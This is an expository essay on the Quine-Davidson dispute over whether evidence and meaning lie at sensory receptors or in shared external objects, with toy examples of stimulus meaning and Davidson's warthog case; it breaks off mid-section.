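# Proximal and distal accounts of evidence in Quine and Davidson

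## Where evidence lies between an object and a belief about it

Proximal and distal accounts of evidence disagree about which part of the causal chain from an object to a belief about it is the evidence for that belief. When a rabbit runs across a field, sunlight reflected from its fur enters a person's eye and sets off receptor cells in the retina. Signals then travel up the optic nerve to the brain, and the person comes to believe that a rabbit is passing and perhaps says "Rabbit." The evidence might be the rabbit, the light at the eye, the firing of the receptors, or some later state of the brain or mind. In ordinary life nobody has to choose, because these nearly always occur together. The choice matters when something goes wrong along the way and one occurs without another, or when two people compare what they have seen, since they can look at the same rabbit but each has separate receptors.

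The American philosophers W. V. Quine (1908–2000) and Donald Davidson (1917–2003) disagreed for years about where the evidence lies. Quine placed it at the firing sensory receptors. Davidson, who regarded Quine as his mentor and built much of his own philosophy of language on Quine's, thought that philosophers should look further out, to the object itself, such as a rabbit. Bergström, in *Davidson's objections to Quine's empiricism*, quotes Davidson as writing that knowledge of the world depends on "elaborate and perilous causal sequences" that start with an event, such as a rabbit scurrying by, and end in beliefs. Davidson then asked where along the sequence to find whatever gives the beliefs their content and the words their meaning, which differs slightly but importantly from asking where the evidence lies.

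### What Quine wanted to explain

Quine's choice is hard to understand apart from its purpose. Earlier empiricists had hoped to give science a secure foundation in sense experience. David Hume identified bodies with sense impressions. Rudolf Carnap, in 1928, tried to reconstruct all talk of bodies from sense experience, logic and set theory. Quine (1969), in *Epistemology Naturalized*, judged that neither approach secured that foundation. Even a modest generalization covers more cases than anyone has observed, so observations cannot prove it. Translating talk of bodies into talk of sense experience also fails, because a single sentence about bodies usually has no observable consequences of its own; only a sizable block of theory does.

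Quine proposed that we stop trying to justify science from outside and study it as something that happens in nature. A human being receives an input, for instance "certain patterns of irradiation in assorted frequencies," and eventually produces an output, a description of a three-dimensional world and its history. Quine wanted to know how so little input yields so much output, and he was willing to use psychology and the rest of science to find out. Earlier epistemologists would have objected that this is circular, and Quine agreed that it would be if the aim were still to deduce science from something more certain.

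This is why Quine wrote about receptors where his predecessors wrote about sensations. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he deliberately replaced "experience" and "sense data" with "the triggering of sensory receptors" because the older terms were too unclear for the explanation he wanted. The change also disposed of an old puzzle about whether the observation is the two-dimensional light on the retina or the solid scene people see without consciously working it out. Quine answered that one can talk about the receptors and leave open what the person is aware of. Their stimulation, he wrote, is "all the evidence anybody has had to go on" in arriving at a picture of the world.

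Quine later became more careful with the word "evidence". In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine (1992) defined a stimulation as the time-ordered set of all the outward-facing receptors that fire in one subject on one occasion, and said he could do without "evidence" as a technical term. He still studied the flow from receptors to theory, but the claim that he located evidence at the nerve endings fits his 1969 wording better than his wording of the 1990s.

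### Observation sentences

Quine needed something to connect nerve firings to theories, which consist of sentences. He used observation sentences, such as "It's raining," "It's getting cold" and "That's a rabbit." Such a sentence is true on some occasions and false on others, unlike "Men are mortal." A speaker who has the right sort of stimulation agrees to it immediately, without investigating further. All competent speakers who witness the occasion must also give the same verdict, which excludes reports of private feelings.

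Quine admitted that the class of observation sentences has no sharp boundary. Someone who has always been sure about "That's a swan" may hesitate over a black one. Membership also depends on whose agreement counts. "Hydrogen sulfide is escaping" is observational enough among chemists, who know the smell, but a stricter standard requires agreement among all speakers of the language who have the five senses.

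Observation sentences have two roles in Quine's system. The first is in testing theories. Quine joined pairs of observation sentences into generalizations of the form "Whenever this, that," which he called observation categoricals. An example is "When the sun comes up, the birds sing." Anyone who observes a sunrise while the birds are silent has refuted this generalization and shown that any body of theory that implies it contains an error. The second role is in learning to talk. A child's first sentences are one-word observation sentences such as "Milk," which the child learns by hearing adults use them when milk is present.

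So the sentences that carry the evidence for science are also the ones from which people first learn what words mean. Quine saw no harm in this, and in 1969 he deliberately joined the theory of knowledge to the theory of meaning, on the grounds that the first is about evidence, the second is about verification, and "evidence is verification." Much of the later dispute with Davidson arises because anyone who moves the evidence for an observation sentence from the nerves to the rabbit will seem to have moved its meaning too.

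### Translating and interpreting an unknown language

Quine and Davidson both developed their views of meaning by imagining a linguist in the field. In Quine's version, radical translation, the linguist has no dictionary, bilingual helper or related language to work from. A rabbit runs past and a native speaker says "Gavagai." The linguist guesses that this means "Rabbit." The next time a rabbit appears, the linguist says "Gavagai" and watches whether the speaker agrees. The linguist also has to guess which gestures or sounds count as agreement. If the guesses keep working, the linguist enters "Rabbit" in the translation manual.

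The story is best known for Quine's conclusion that several incompatible translation manuals could fit everything the speakers ever do, but it also matters to the dispute about evidence because of the data it gives the linguist. Quine limited those data to "native utterances and their outwardly observable circumstances," such as people talking and the rabbits around them. The linguist never inspects anyone's retina. Yet in *Word and Object* (1960), Quine described the linguist as matching sentences by their stimulus meaning, roughly the range of nerve firings that would lead a speaker to agree or disagree.

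Davidson's counterpart is radical interpretation. Whether a speaker accepts a sentence depends on both what the sentence means and what the speaker believes, and the interpreter starts out knowing neither. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, the interpreter assumes that the speaker believes more or less what the interpreter would believe in the same position, and departs from this only when the speaker's history or other beliefs make a mistake more likely. This provisionally settles what the speaker believes, so the interpreter can work on meaning. If speakers accept "Gavagai" when and only when they can see a rabbit, the interpreter concludes that "Gavagai," said by a given speaker at a given time, is true if and only if a rabbit is visible to that speaker then.

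Quine's linguist ends up with a list that pairs foreign sentences with English ones, while Davidson's ends up with one that pairs them with conditions in the world. Davidson's linguist therefore states what "Gavagai" means by referring to the rabbit, without referring to nerves.

### The two labels

Davidson supplied the terms "proximal" and "distal" for this debate in "Meaning, Truth, and Evidence," a paper he gave in 1988. The proximal stimulus is the event at the subject's sensory surface, which for Quine is the firing of receptors. The distal stimulus is the object or event in the surroundings that causes the firing, such as a rabbit running past. A proximal account ties meaning or evidence to the firing, and a distal account ties it to the rabbit.

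Bergström objects that the causes of a belief about a rabbit extend back beyond the rabbit, to whatever startled it and, before that, to its parents. A distal theorist therefore has to explain why the relevant cause is the rabbit and not something earlier or later in the causal chain. Davidson's answer was triangulation, the idea that content depends on two creatures responding to a common cause and to each other.

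Davidson also thought that Quine had held both views without settling on one, and the texts give some support for this. A few pages after calling receptor stimulation all the evidence there is, Quine says in the same 1969 essay that a child learns words in the presence of external stimuli, "for they must act both on the child and on the speaker" who is teaching. A rabbit can act on both, but receptor firings cannot, since the child's firings belong to the child alone.

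### Meaning, justification and truth

Some of the confusion in the dispute clears up once three questions are separated: what gives a sentence its meaning, what justifies a person in believing it, and what makes it true. Bergström sorts empiricist theories by these questions and locates the disagreement between Quine and Davidson in meaning and evidence rather than truth.

Quine and Davidson hardly differ about truth. For Quine, "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. To call the sentence true is just to say something about snow, and sensory receptors play no part in its truth. When Davidson attacked empiricism in the 1970s, Quine replied that the attack succeeded against empiricism as a theory of truth but not against empiricism as a theory of warranted belief. He repeated the distinction in *Pursuit of Truth*: "Truth is one thing, warranted belief another."

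Quine and Davidson differ widely about justification, though "distal" describes Davidson's position poorly. He held that only another belief can be a reason for a belief. A passing rabbit or a nerve firing can cause a belief, but neither can justify it. If his account of evidence is distal, it is so indirectly, because rabbits help to determine what people's observational beliefs are about, and those beliefs then support others.

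Meaning is the hardest of the three to sort out. Greimann (2005) identifies Davidson's target as "semantic empiricism", the doctrine that sensory impressions, or some similar kind of evidence, completely determine meaning. But Quine denied that he and Davidson were on opposite sides. "My position in semantics is as distal as his," he wrote in 1993, arguing that observation sentences are about things like rain and rabbits and that his choice of stimulus was irrelevant to this. Bergström is not convinced that the two positions coincide. A sentence can be about rain while a speaker's nerve firings still determine when he will use it, and Bergström thinks that Quine worked with two notions of meaning, one for what a sentence is about and one for what determines its use.

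An example from Bergström shows how the answers can differ. A man looks out of his office window on a dry day. Unknown to him, somebody is manipulating his nerve endings by remote control so that they fire just as they do when he sees rain. He concludes that it is raining. His belief is false because the weather is dry, whatever the state of his nerves. His sentence still means that it is raining, arguably because he and his neighbors learned it in actual rain. Bergström says the man is justified, because he learned the sentence properly, is using it exactly as he learned to, and is not at fault for the trick.

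Someone who accepts all of those answers is distal about truth and meaning and proximal about justification, and these positions are consistent. Someone who was also distal about justification, and counted only the rain itself as evidence of rain, would have to say that the man has no evidence, which seems harsh. A successful argument for one answer therefore does not by itself establish the others. Even if Davidson is right that shared objects fix what words mean, it would take a further argument to show that nerve firings justify nothing.

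### Dates

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* remarks that Quine rarely changed his mind outright during his long career. He did keep revising his views on the stimulus, so it helps to know when he wrote a given sentence.

| Date | Text or meeting |
|---|---|
| 1960 | Quine's *Word and Object* |
| 1965 | Quine's lecture "Propositional Objects" |
| 1981 | Quine's *Theories and Things* |
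| 1986 | Closed conference at Stanford with Quine, Davidson, Burton Dreben and Dagfinn Føllesdal |
| 1988 | Conference on Quine's philosophy at Washington University, St. Louis |
| 1990 | First edition of *Pursuit of Truth*; Davidson's "Meaning, Truth, and Evidence" in print |
| 1992 | Revised edition of *Pursuit of Truth* |
| 1995–96 | Quine's *From Stimulus to Science* and "Progress on Two Fronts" |

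## The rabbit and the counterfeit rabbit: Quine's case for nerve endings

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) argued that when a field linguist tries out "Gavagai" on a speaker, a stimulation prompts the speaker to agree. A linguist who equates "Gavagai" with "Rabbit" therefore has to match stimulations, not animals. Quine thought it slightly wrong, though it seems natural, to say that the linguist is finding out whether the speaker agrees when a rabbit is there and disagrees when there isn't one.

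"Stimulation can remain the same though the rabbit be supplanted by a counterfeit," Quine wrote. A good stuffed rabbit, placed far enough away in the grass, will get the same "yes" from the speaker as a live one. The speaker can also stop agreeing while the real rabbit stays where it is, because the angle or lighting changes or the fur no longer stands out against the background.

Quine meant "prompts" causally. Suppose the sentence were "Someone is away tracking a giraffe." On a day when this is true, the speaker will agree to it whenever the linguist asks, but what he sees at that moment has nothing to do with his answer. The linguist therefore looks for stimulations that change the verdict. If the speaker says no, then says yes to the same question after a new stimulation, the linguist can conclude that the new stimulation made the difference.

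Quine had a further reason to favor nerve endings. Since there are no unicorns or goblins, a linguist who matched words to animals could not tell "unicorn" and "goblin" apart. Yet some patterns of light would lead a speaker to agree to "Unicorn?" and not to "Goblin?" This advantage over a distal account is smaller than it looks. Bergström quotes Davidson's rule that two speakers share a meaning when the same objects or events "cause or would cause" them to agree and disagree. Davidson can therefore appeal to the unicorns that would have caused agreement if there had been any, and Quine needs the same kind of counterfactual for stimulations that nobody ever receives.

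### Stimulus meaning, defined and computed

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine identified a visual stimulation with "the pattern of chromatic irradiation of the eye." A single still pattern is not enough, because a viewer who sees a rabbit image flashed for an instant in a film with no rabbits may not agree to "Rabbit," though the same image would have prompted agreement in a better setting. Davidson, who read drafts of the book, raised this difficulty. Quine answered it by taking stretches of changing light, up to a maximum length he called the modulus, and by imagining the eyes blindfolded before and after. He counted the whole visual field, since a sentence like "Fine weather" is not tied to any one part of it, and he included the other senses in the same way. A stimulation is also a repeatable type, not a dated event, because the definition has to cover stimulations that never occur.

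A stimulation *s* belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence for a speaker if and only if there is some stimulation *s′* such that, if the speaker received *s′*, heard the sentence as a question, then received *s* and heard the question again, he would dissent the first time and assent the second. Swapping "assent" and "dissent" in this definition gives the negative stimulus meaning. The stimulus meaning is the ordered pair of the two, affirmative first. It is relative to a speaker, a time and a choice of modulus.

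Suppose a speaker has just six sensory receptors, numbered 1 to 6. We can describe each stimulation by the set of receptors that fire, as Quine did in his later work. For simplicity, we can ignore the order in which they fire.

| In front of the speaker | Receptors that fire | Verdict on "Gavagai?" |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit by day | {1, 2, 5} | Assent |
| Stuffed rabbit by day | {1, 2, 5} | Assent |
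| Warthog | {2, 4, 6} | Dissent |
| Rabbit at dusk | {3} | None |

The set {1, 2, 5} passes the affirmative test, with {2, 4, 6} as the earlier stimulation: the speaker says no after the warthog and yes after the rabbit. In the other order, {2, 4, 6} passes the negative test. The set {3} passes neither, because the speaker gives no verdict. As far as these four situations go, the stimulus meaning of "Gavagai" for this speaker is

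⟨ {{1, 2, 5}}, {{2, 4, 6}} ⟩.

Receptor 2 fires for both the rabbit and the warthog, so its firing alone does not distinguish them. The whole set of firing receptors matters. Six receptors allow 64 such sets, including the empty one, and a complete stimulus meaning would place each set on the affirmative side, the negative side or neither, even if the speaker never encountered most of them.

The table has four rows, but the pair has only two entries. The live rabbit and the stuffed one contribute a single entry, {1, 2, 5}, and the pair does not show that this entry has two sources. The dusk rabbit contributes nothing, although it may be the same animal as in the first row. Sorting the rows by what was actually there would put the first and last together and the stuffed rabbit elsewhere, but the speaker's verdicts do not follow that sorting.

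The result does not depend on the numbers chosen. If a verdict depends only on the stimulation, and two situations produce the same stimulation, then the speaker will give the same answer in both, whatever the sentence. So "Gavagai" will have the same stimulus meaning as "Rabbit or convincing fake." Lengthening the modulus helps somewhat. If the stimulation lasts long enough for the speaker to walk up and prod the stuffed rabbit, it will fire different receptors from a live one and he will change his mind. But a fake that also felt like a live rabbit when prodded would bring the problem back.

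### How much the counterfeit case proves

Quine acknowledged that stimulus meaning does not capture everything people mean by "rabbit." Later in the same chapter he ranked sentences by how much a speaker's assent or dissent depends on background information as well as current stimulation. "Red" depends on very little background information, while "Bachelor," said at the sight of a man's face, depends almost entirely on what the speaker already knows about him, so it would be absurd to treat its stimulus meaning as its meaning. "Rabbit" is much closer to "Red," but Quine allowed that it is a little like "Bachelor," citing papier-mâché counterfeits as evidence.

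Quine gave other cases in which background information affects whether a speaker agrees. A speaker who saw rabbits in the field an hour ago may agree to "Gavagai?" after seeing only a slight movement in the grass, when the linguist would not. Local people may also know that a certain long-winged fly accompanies rabbits, and so recognize a badly glimpsed rabbit by the fly above it. A linguist who has never heard of the fly will have a different stimulus meaning for "Rabbit" from the one that local people have for "Gavagai." Quine concluded that a translator relies on a close enough match between stimulus meanings and explains away the remaining differences. He also doubted that anyone could say, in such cases, which part of the speaker's readiness to agree comes from the meaning of the word and which from shared knowledge about rabbits.

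So the counterfeit case is good evidence about what makes a trained speaker say yes, but weaker evidence about what the sentence means. Most people would say that a speaker who agrees to "Gavagai?" when shown a stuffed rabbit is mistaken, and he can be mistaken only if the sentence is about rabbits and not about whatever looks like them.

Quine stopped at the surface of the body and thought it would be wrong to look further in, even if one could. Two people can receive the same light and give different answers because their brains differ, so an argument from what makes the difference to the verdict might seem to lead into the brain. But each person's nerves have their own routing and history of habits, and Quine was after the usage that society has trained into everyone. He could study that usage only through "conditions normally subject to social assessment." Outsiders can estimate what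 light reaches a speaker's eye from where he stands and which way he is facing.

In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine also defended choosing the surface by citing natural science's finding that information about the world reaches people only through impacts on their sensory receptors. He treated this as a fallible discovery. If extraordinary evidence ever turned up for telepathy, he wrote, people would have an additional input and empiricism would be false.

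### Why not begin with the rabbit?

The counterfeit is the better-known argument, but Quine had a deeper reason for placing evidence at the nerve endings. He wanted to explain how people come to take it for granted, as adults do, that the world contains separate, lasting things such as rabbits. He called this process reification. If he had begun by saying that the evidence for "Rabbit" is a rabbit, he would have assumed what he was trying to explain.

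Quine had described the child's side of this in 1960. To an adult, a mother is one person who comes and goes, red is a color scattered over many objects, and water is a stuff. To the infant, each is just something that keeps turning up, and the infant's greeting in each case amounts to "more mama, more red, more water." Even a child who says "apples" in front of a heap of apples may not have grasped that there are several distinct ones, and may think that "apples" is the word for apple stuff when it comes in heaps. Adults can find out only by talking with the child about *this* apple, *another* apple and the *same* apple as before.

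In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine traced how people gradually come to speak of objects. The observation sentences "Pebble" and "Blue," joined by "and," hold even of a scene with a white pebble in one place and a blue flower in another. "Blue pebble" requires the blue and the pebble to be in the same spot, and Quine saw this requirement as the first hint of an object that has both features. The claim that a cat will avoid fish after eating bad fish and getting sick requires still more, since the same cat has to last from the first meal to the later refusals. Quine's last example was whether the penny in his pocket was the one that had been there last week. He couldn't tell by looking at it, and would have had to reconstruct where he had been since then, what he had worn and what he had spent. He concluded that people get lasting objects from theory and not from observation sentences alone.

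Kemp (2022), in *Observation Sentences Revisited*, agrees with Quine here and, borrowing a quip from Bertrand Russell, says that to assume the object at the outset is to prefer theft to honest toil. Kemp adds that some observation sentences, such as "It's dark", have no particular object to start from. Quine found situations too vague, and too close to the "facts" he had long tried to do without, to take the object's place.

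Quine can talk about rabbits, retinas and desks from the first page without inconsistency, because his project allows him to use current science. He only has to avoid assuming that the learner he describes already grasps objects. But a distal theorist can likewise say that rabbits cause the child's early responses without crediting the child with any idea of a rabbit. Quine's complaint is fair against someone who explains the child's grasp of objects by saying that the child refers to them, but it has less force against someone who only identifies the cause of the child's responses.

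Quine also had an argument that does not depend on children. It pairs every body with its complement, the whole universe except that body, then reinterprets "rabbit" to be true of rabbit complements and every other word to fit. No sentence changes from true to false, and people still agree to "There's a rabbit" on exactly the same stimulations. Every test of every theory would come out as it does now. Quine inferred that the evidence for a theory does not depend on which objects the theory is about, as long as the stimulations and the logical structure stay the same. A distal theorist can answer that the rabbit still causes the stimulations however anyone interprets the word "rabbit," so if the cause is the evidence, the reinterpretation does not change the evidence.

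### Sentences as wholes and sentences word by word

Quine held that a child can master "That's a rabbit" before having any idea of rabbits as objects, even though the sentence contains the word "rabbit." He explained that one can take an observation sentence in two ways. Taken as a whole, it is a response the speaker has learned to connect with a range of stimulations, and its words are only syllables. Taken word by word, it is built from parts that also occur in other sentences. His example is a sentence whose most technical word is "water," which also appears in chemistry, in sentences that contain "H₂O." Once a speaker knows those sentences, logic connects them with what the speaker says about puddles.

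Quine needed both, because without the first, observation sentences would have no direct tie to the senses, and without the second they could not bear on any theory. He used the distinction against philosophers who held that all observation is loaded with theory. He thought they were right about the sentence as an adult can analyze it afterward, but that this does not show a child needed the theory to learn the sentence. Kemp compares observation sentences at their most basic to bird calls, and says that a creature with only these and "Whenever this, that" sentences would not yet fully refer to anything.

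The distinction also helps with the stuffed rabbit. Taken as a whole, "Rabbit" is what the speaker has learned to say on receiving {1, 2, 5}, and Quine held that there is no room for error so far as a verdict depends directly on present stimulation. A mistake becomes possible when the speaker also knows something about rabbits that isn't true of a stuffed one, such as that they breathe. He can then analyze what he said and find that it was false.

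### From a pink mineral to chemistry

Quine still had to explain how anything so simple can test a theory. In *Pursuit of Truth*, he imagined a team of mineralogists who find an unfamiliar pinkish crystal and call it litholite. One of them guesses its chemical composition and deduces, from that guess and accepted chemistry, that any piece of litholite will give off hydrogen sulfide when heated above 180°C. The team then heats a piece and smells it. They can check the prediction directly this way because they all recognize litholite by sight and hydrogen sulfide by smell, and they can read a thermometer.

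They check an observation categorical, "Whenever this is heated litholite, it gives off hydrogen sulfide." The "whenever" is essential because a theory consists of sentences that are true or false once and for all, so it cannot by itself imply a sentence like "There is a smell of hydrogen sulfide," which is true on one occasion and false on the next. A theory can imply a generalization made from two such sentences, because the generalization is true or false once and for all.

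The mineralogists have shown that their guess about composition (*H*) and the accepted chemistry (*T*) together imply the observation categorical (*O*). If they heat the mineral and smell nothing, *O* is false, so *H* and *T* cannot both be true. Logic does not determine which they should give up. They will normally drop *H*, because they were already unsure of it, but they could keep it and change something in *T*. Quine thought that scientists in this position try to disturb as little of the theory as they can and to keep it simple. They leave mathematics alone because every branch of science uses it, and changing it would disrupt them all. If the smell does appear, *H* has survived the test and may be true, but it has not been proved.

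Quine used the same apparatus to define the empirical content of a theory for a given speaker. He first set aside categoricals that no stimulation could refute, which he called analytic, and he called the rest synthetic. In the toy case, suppose that the speaker assents to "Animal" on {1, 2, 5} and on {2, 4, 6}, for both rabbits and warthogs. The affirmative stimulus meaning of "Rabbit" then lies inside that of "Animal," so "Whenever there is a rabbit, there is an animal" is analytic for this speaker. The empirical content of a theory is the set of synthetic observation categoricals that it implies, together with any others whose corresponding parts have the same stimulus meanings.

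Suppose that, in such a test, some naturalists hold a theory that implies "Whenever there is a rabbit, it runs when someone comes near." They approach the stuffed rabbit and receive {1, 2, 5}, but nothing runs. The categorical has failed, so something in the theory has to change. They will probably keep the claim that live rabbits run and give up the assumption that whatever looks like this at twenty paces is a rabbit, adding that some of these things are stuffed. On Quine's account, then, people can tell a rabbit from a counterfeit, but they need a theory and several observations to do so, because no single observation sentence is enough.

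Quine admitted that this picture is tidier than actual science. No chemist lists every assumption behind an experiment. Many accepted truths, such as "salt dissolves in water", hold only if nothing unusual interferes, and nobody has spelled out what would count as unusual. Some of the broadest laws may never imply an observation categorical outright, and Quine's definition of empirical content does not apply to those.

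### Why Quine gave up the word "evidence"

Quine's account runs from stimulations, through observation sentences and categoricals, to theories, and it has little need for the word "evidence". People ordinarily say that the evidence for science is observation, but Quine found "observation" awkward to analyze. Other philosophers had tried to clarify it by talking about observable objects and events. He thought this left a gap, because objects are some way off from what a person immediately receives. He avoided the gap by speaking of triggered receptors, which also let him do without both words, if evidence is observation. He accepted the odd consequence that what science predicts is stimulation.

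Davidson complained that Quine had never explained what evidence is. According to Vilardo's *Between the Proximal and the Distal* (2022), Quine agreed in a 1990 reply and added that the word "evidence" therefore played no part in his theory of evidence. He said that the theory of knowledge can likewise do without the concept of knowledge.

This is a reasonable position, but it makes the claim that Quine located evidence at the nerve endings harder to assess. A nerve firing is not a sentence, so it cannot imply or contradict a theory. The sentence "This is litholite" can help to do either, and it is about a mineral. In Quine's later work, the causal input is at the nerves, while the sentences that test a theory are mostly about things outside the body.

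### Light on the eye, or nerves firing?

The 1960 book is less definite than Quine's later ones about what the stimulus is. When he defines a visual stimulation as a pattern of irradiation of the eye, he seems to mean light. He also says that the linguist's data include "the forces that he sees impinging on the native's surfaces," and that when several people look at something red, much the same red light falls on all their retinas. Elsewhere in the book he writes of events in the body, such as impacts at nerve endings, "nerve hits," and the chemical effects of red light in the retina.

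The counterfeit argument works on either reading, because a stuffed rabbit that reflects the same light as a live one will also fire the same receptors in the same person. The readings differ only when a second person is involved. The same kind of light can reach two people's eyes, so on the first reading it makes sense to say, as Quine does, that "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning for the native speaker and the linguist. On the second reading it is far from clear what that could mean, since the two share no receptors. Quine soon settled on the second. Vilardo quotes a 1965 piece in which Quine writes that, on his understanding of stimulation, one could equate two people's stimulations only by supposing that their receptors match, and that this would be absurd.

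Other passages in the book sound as though the shared object mattered most. The preface opens by calling language a social art, and Quine adds that people learning it depend entirely on cues that others can observe too. On the first page of the text he says that the earliest things we talk about are "things glimpsed, not glimpses." His example of a square tile makes the same point. Several people look at the tile from different sides, and each gets a differently skewed four-sided image on the retina, but they all call it square. Nobody learns the easier rule of saying "square" only when the image on one's own retina is square, because the people one learns from see the tile from other positions.

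An even clearer case involves two men, one of whom cannot tell red from green by color alone. Society has trained both by approving when they say "red" while looking at something red. The color-blind man has learned to rely on brightness, shape and setting, so he calls a lobster red only after it has been boiled. The men's receptors respond quite differently, but the men agree pretty well about which things are red, and Quine remarks that uniformity comes "where it matters socially."

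Vilardo takes these passages as proof that *Word and Object* contains both a proximal and a distal view, and suggests that the argument with Davidson was a main reason Quine later revised his account. The two sets of passages are easier to reconcile than this suggests. Most of the distal ones concern how people teach words and correct each other, while the counterfeit passage concerns what prompts a response from a speaker who has already learned the words. Even in the teaching case, Quine did not appeal to the object alone. The adult approves of a child's "Red" partly because red light is falling on the adult's own retina. Still, neither of them can see the other's retina, and before approving, the adult checks whether the thing the child is looking at is red.

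## The warthog taken for a rabbit: Davidson's case for shared objects

Davidson thought that what people's words mean should depend on things they can observe together. In an autobiographical essay quoted in George's *Linguistic Practice and Its Discontents* (2004), he recalled balking at Quine's appeal to nerve endings and preferring the "object or event or situation in the world speaker and hearer naturally shared." His main example against Quine comes from his 1988 paper "Meaning, Truth, and Evidence." In it, two people get the same stimulation from two different animals, whereas in Quine's stuffed rabbit example, one speaker gets the same stimulation from a stuffed rabbit as from a live one.

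Davidson imagines a man who, when a warthog trots by, has exactly the patterns of stimulation that Davidson has when a rabbit is in view. The man says "Gavagai!" An interpreter who goes by stimulus meaning has to translate this as "Lo, a rabbit," although the interpreter is looking at a warthog and there is no rabbit. In the passage, which Greimann (2005) quotes in full in *Davidson's Criticism of the Proximal Theory of Meaning*, Davidson says that the story is not absurd and needs "simply a rearranged sensorium," meaning that the man's senses are arranged differently from the interpreter's.

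Suppose the interpreter's six receptors fire as in the earlier example, {1, 2, 5} for a rabbit and {2, 4, 6} for a warthog. The speaker has six receptors with the same numbers, but {2, 4, 6} fire for a rabbit and {1, 2, 5} for a warthog.

| Animal | Interpreter's receptors | Speaker's receptors | Speaker's verdict on "Gavagai?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | {1, 2, 5} | {2, 4, 6} | Dissent |
| Warthog | {2, 4, 6} | {1, 2, 5} | Assent |

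The speaker assents to "Gavagai" on {1, 2, 5} and dissents on {2, 4, 6}, so its stimulus meaning for him is

⟨ {{1, 2, 5}}, {{2, 4, 6}} ⟩.

The interpreter's word "Rabbit" has the same pair, and the interpreter's word "Warthog" has the reverse. A rule that matches stimulus meanings therefore translates "Gavagai" as "Rabbit," which makes the speaker wrong in both rows. Under this translation, he says that a passing warthog is a rabbit, and he denies that a passing rabbit is one when the interpreter asks "Gavagai?" Showing the speaker more animals will not help, because his responses will follow the same pattern.

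Sorting the speaker's verdicts by animal shows that warthogs cause him to assent to "Gavagai" and rabbits cause him to dissent. The interpreter uses "Warthog" the same way, so a rule that matches causes translates "Gavagai" as "Warthog" and makes the speaker right in both cases. This is surely the better translation. If the speaker shouts "Gavagai!" because a warthog is charging at the interpreter, an interpreter who translates it as "Rabbit" won't know he is in danger.

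Davidson went on to argue that a theory that allows a speaker to be this wrong leads to general skepticism. Even without that argument, the example counts against using the proximal rule to translate.

### Two tests for sameness of meaning

As Vilardo explains, stimulus meaning provides a test of when two sentences mean the same, and the two theories can give different results on that question. Quine was not looking for an object to call the meaning of a sentence. On the proximal test, one person's observation sentence means the same as another's if and only if the same patterns of stimulation prompt both people to assent and the same patterns prompt both to dissent. On Davidson's distal test, the sentences mean the same when "identical events, objects or situations cause or would cause assent and dissent." If everyone's nerves responded alike, the two tests would nearly always agree.

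Bergström sees a difficulty in the word "identical." Yesterday's rain and today's rain are different events, yet each caused him to say "It's raining." The distal test then seems to imply that the sentence changed its meaning overnight. He considers replacing "identical events" with "events of the same kind," but that requires a criterion for when two events are of the same kind. If the criterion is that people respond to them with the same words, then people's habits of speech, not the events, fix the meaning.

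The words "or would cause" partly resolve this difficulty. The test can compare everything that would have prompted a speaker's assent yesterday with everything that would prompt it today, and today's rain belongs to both sets. Quine's own definition addresses the same difficulty by using repeatable types of stimulation.

A distal theory, Davidson wrote, "connects meaning directly to the conditions that make sentences true or false." Under the distal rule, "Gavagai" means whatever regularly causes the speaker to assent to it, so he could hardly have turned out to be wrong most of the time. The fact that he is always right under this rule therefore does not show that the rule is correct. The example is persuasive because there is no independent reason to think that the man is confused about warthogs. He can pick them out, avoid them and warn other people about them.

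Greimann denies that the man is wrong under the proximal theory. In his view, Davidson uses nerve firings to determine what the sentence means but uses the animal to determine whether it is true. A thoroughly proximal theory would use the firings for both, so "Lo, a rabbit" would be true for a speaker whenever his current stimulation belongs to the sentence's affirmative stimulus meaning. The speaker who receives {1, 2, 5} from a warthog would then speak truly.

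This makes the speaker right, but the interpreter, who receives {2, 4, 6} from the same warthog, would also be telling the truth when he denied that it was a rabbit, even though the two men mean the same thing by the proximal test. Greimann finds this unacceptable and rejects the proximal theory because of it. He compares it to a view that the logician Gottlob Frege attacked, on which each person's word "Moon" stands for an idea in that person's mind. Two people could then say opposite things about the Moon and both be right, so they would have nothing to argue about. Quine could not have made the speaker right in this way anyway, because for him "There's a rabbit" is true only if there is a rabbit, so the speaker is wrong if the proximal translation is correct.

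### From astigmatism to Martians

Nobody has receptors that swap rabbits and warthogs, but Davidson listed other cases for anyone who doubts that such an odd one should decide anything. Astigmatism would yield milder examples, he wrote, and deafness others. Martians who locate objects by sonar, as bats do, would be a more extreme case, and a brain in a vat the most extreme.

Davidson did not work out the ordinary cases, but his point is easy to see. When a man with astigmatism looks at a sharply printed line, his receptors fire roughly as another person's would if the line were blurred. He has learned to call such lines sharp because everyone around him does. Under the proximal rule, we would translate his "sharp" as "blurred" and conclude that he is often mistaken about printed lines. Likewise, a man who is hard of hearing may get from a loud bell what other people get from a faint one,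 and we would have to translate his "loud" as "faint." Each man would count as wrong about only a few things, but millions of people have poor eyesight or hearing, and no one translates them this way.

Davidson lists the Martians with his other examples, but their case is different. Their sonar organs have nothing that corresponds to the cells of a human retina, so no stimulation of theirs is the same as any human visual stimulation. The proximal rule would therefore find no translation for their word for rabbits, rather than a wrong one. George makes this objection, and thinks a theory of meaning has gone badly wrong if it rules out communication with creatures merely because their bodies differ from ours. Quine had worried about the same thing decades earlier in "Propositional Objects," where he asked, "What will we do when we get to Mars?" and called it absurd to suppose that people's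 receptors match.

One can fairly ask, then, whether Quine held the view Davidson was attacking. George quotes *Epistemology Naturalized*, where Quine calls the translation of observation sentences a matter of "identity between the range of stimulations" that would prompt assent to each. This is the proximal test in Quine's own words. But the 1969 book of Quine's essays in which it appeared also contains "Propositional Objects", which gives a strong reason to distrust the test.

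### Can two people have the same stimulation?

Bergström first replies that the warthog argument does not refute the view it is aimed at. Davidson's example requires two men to have the same patterns of stimulation. But a stimulus meaning consists of sets of one person's receptors, so two people can never have the same stimulus meaning for any sentence. Bergström adds that surely nobody would claim they can, and doubts that even Davidson would.

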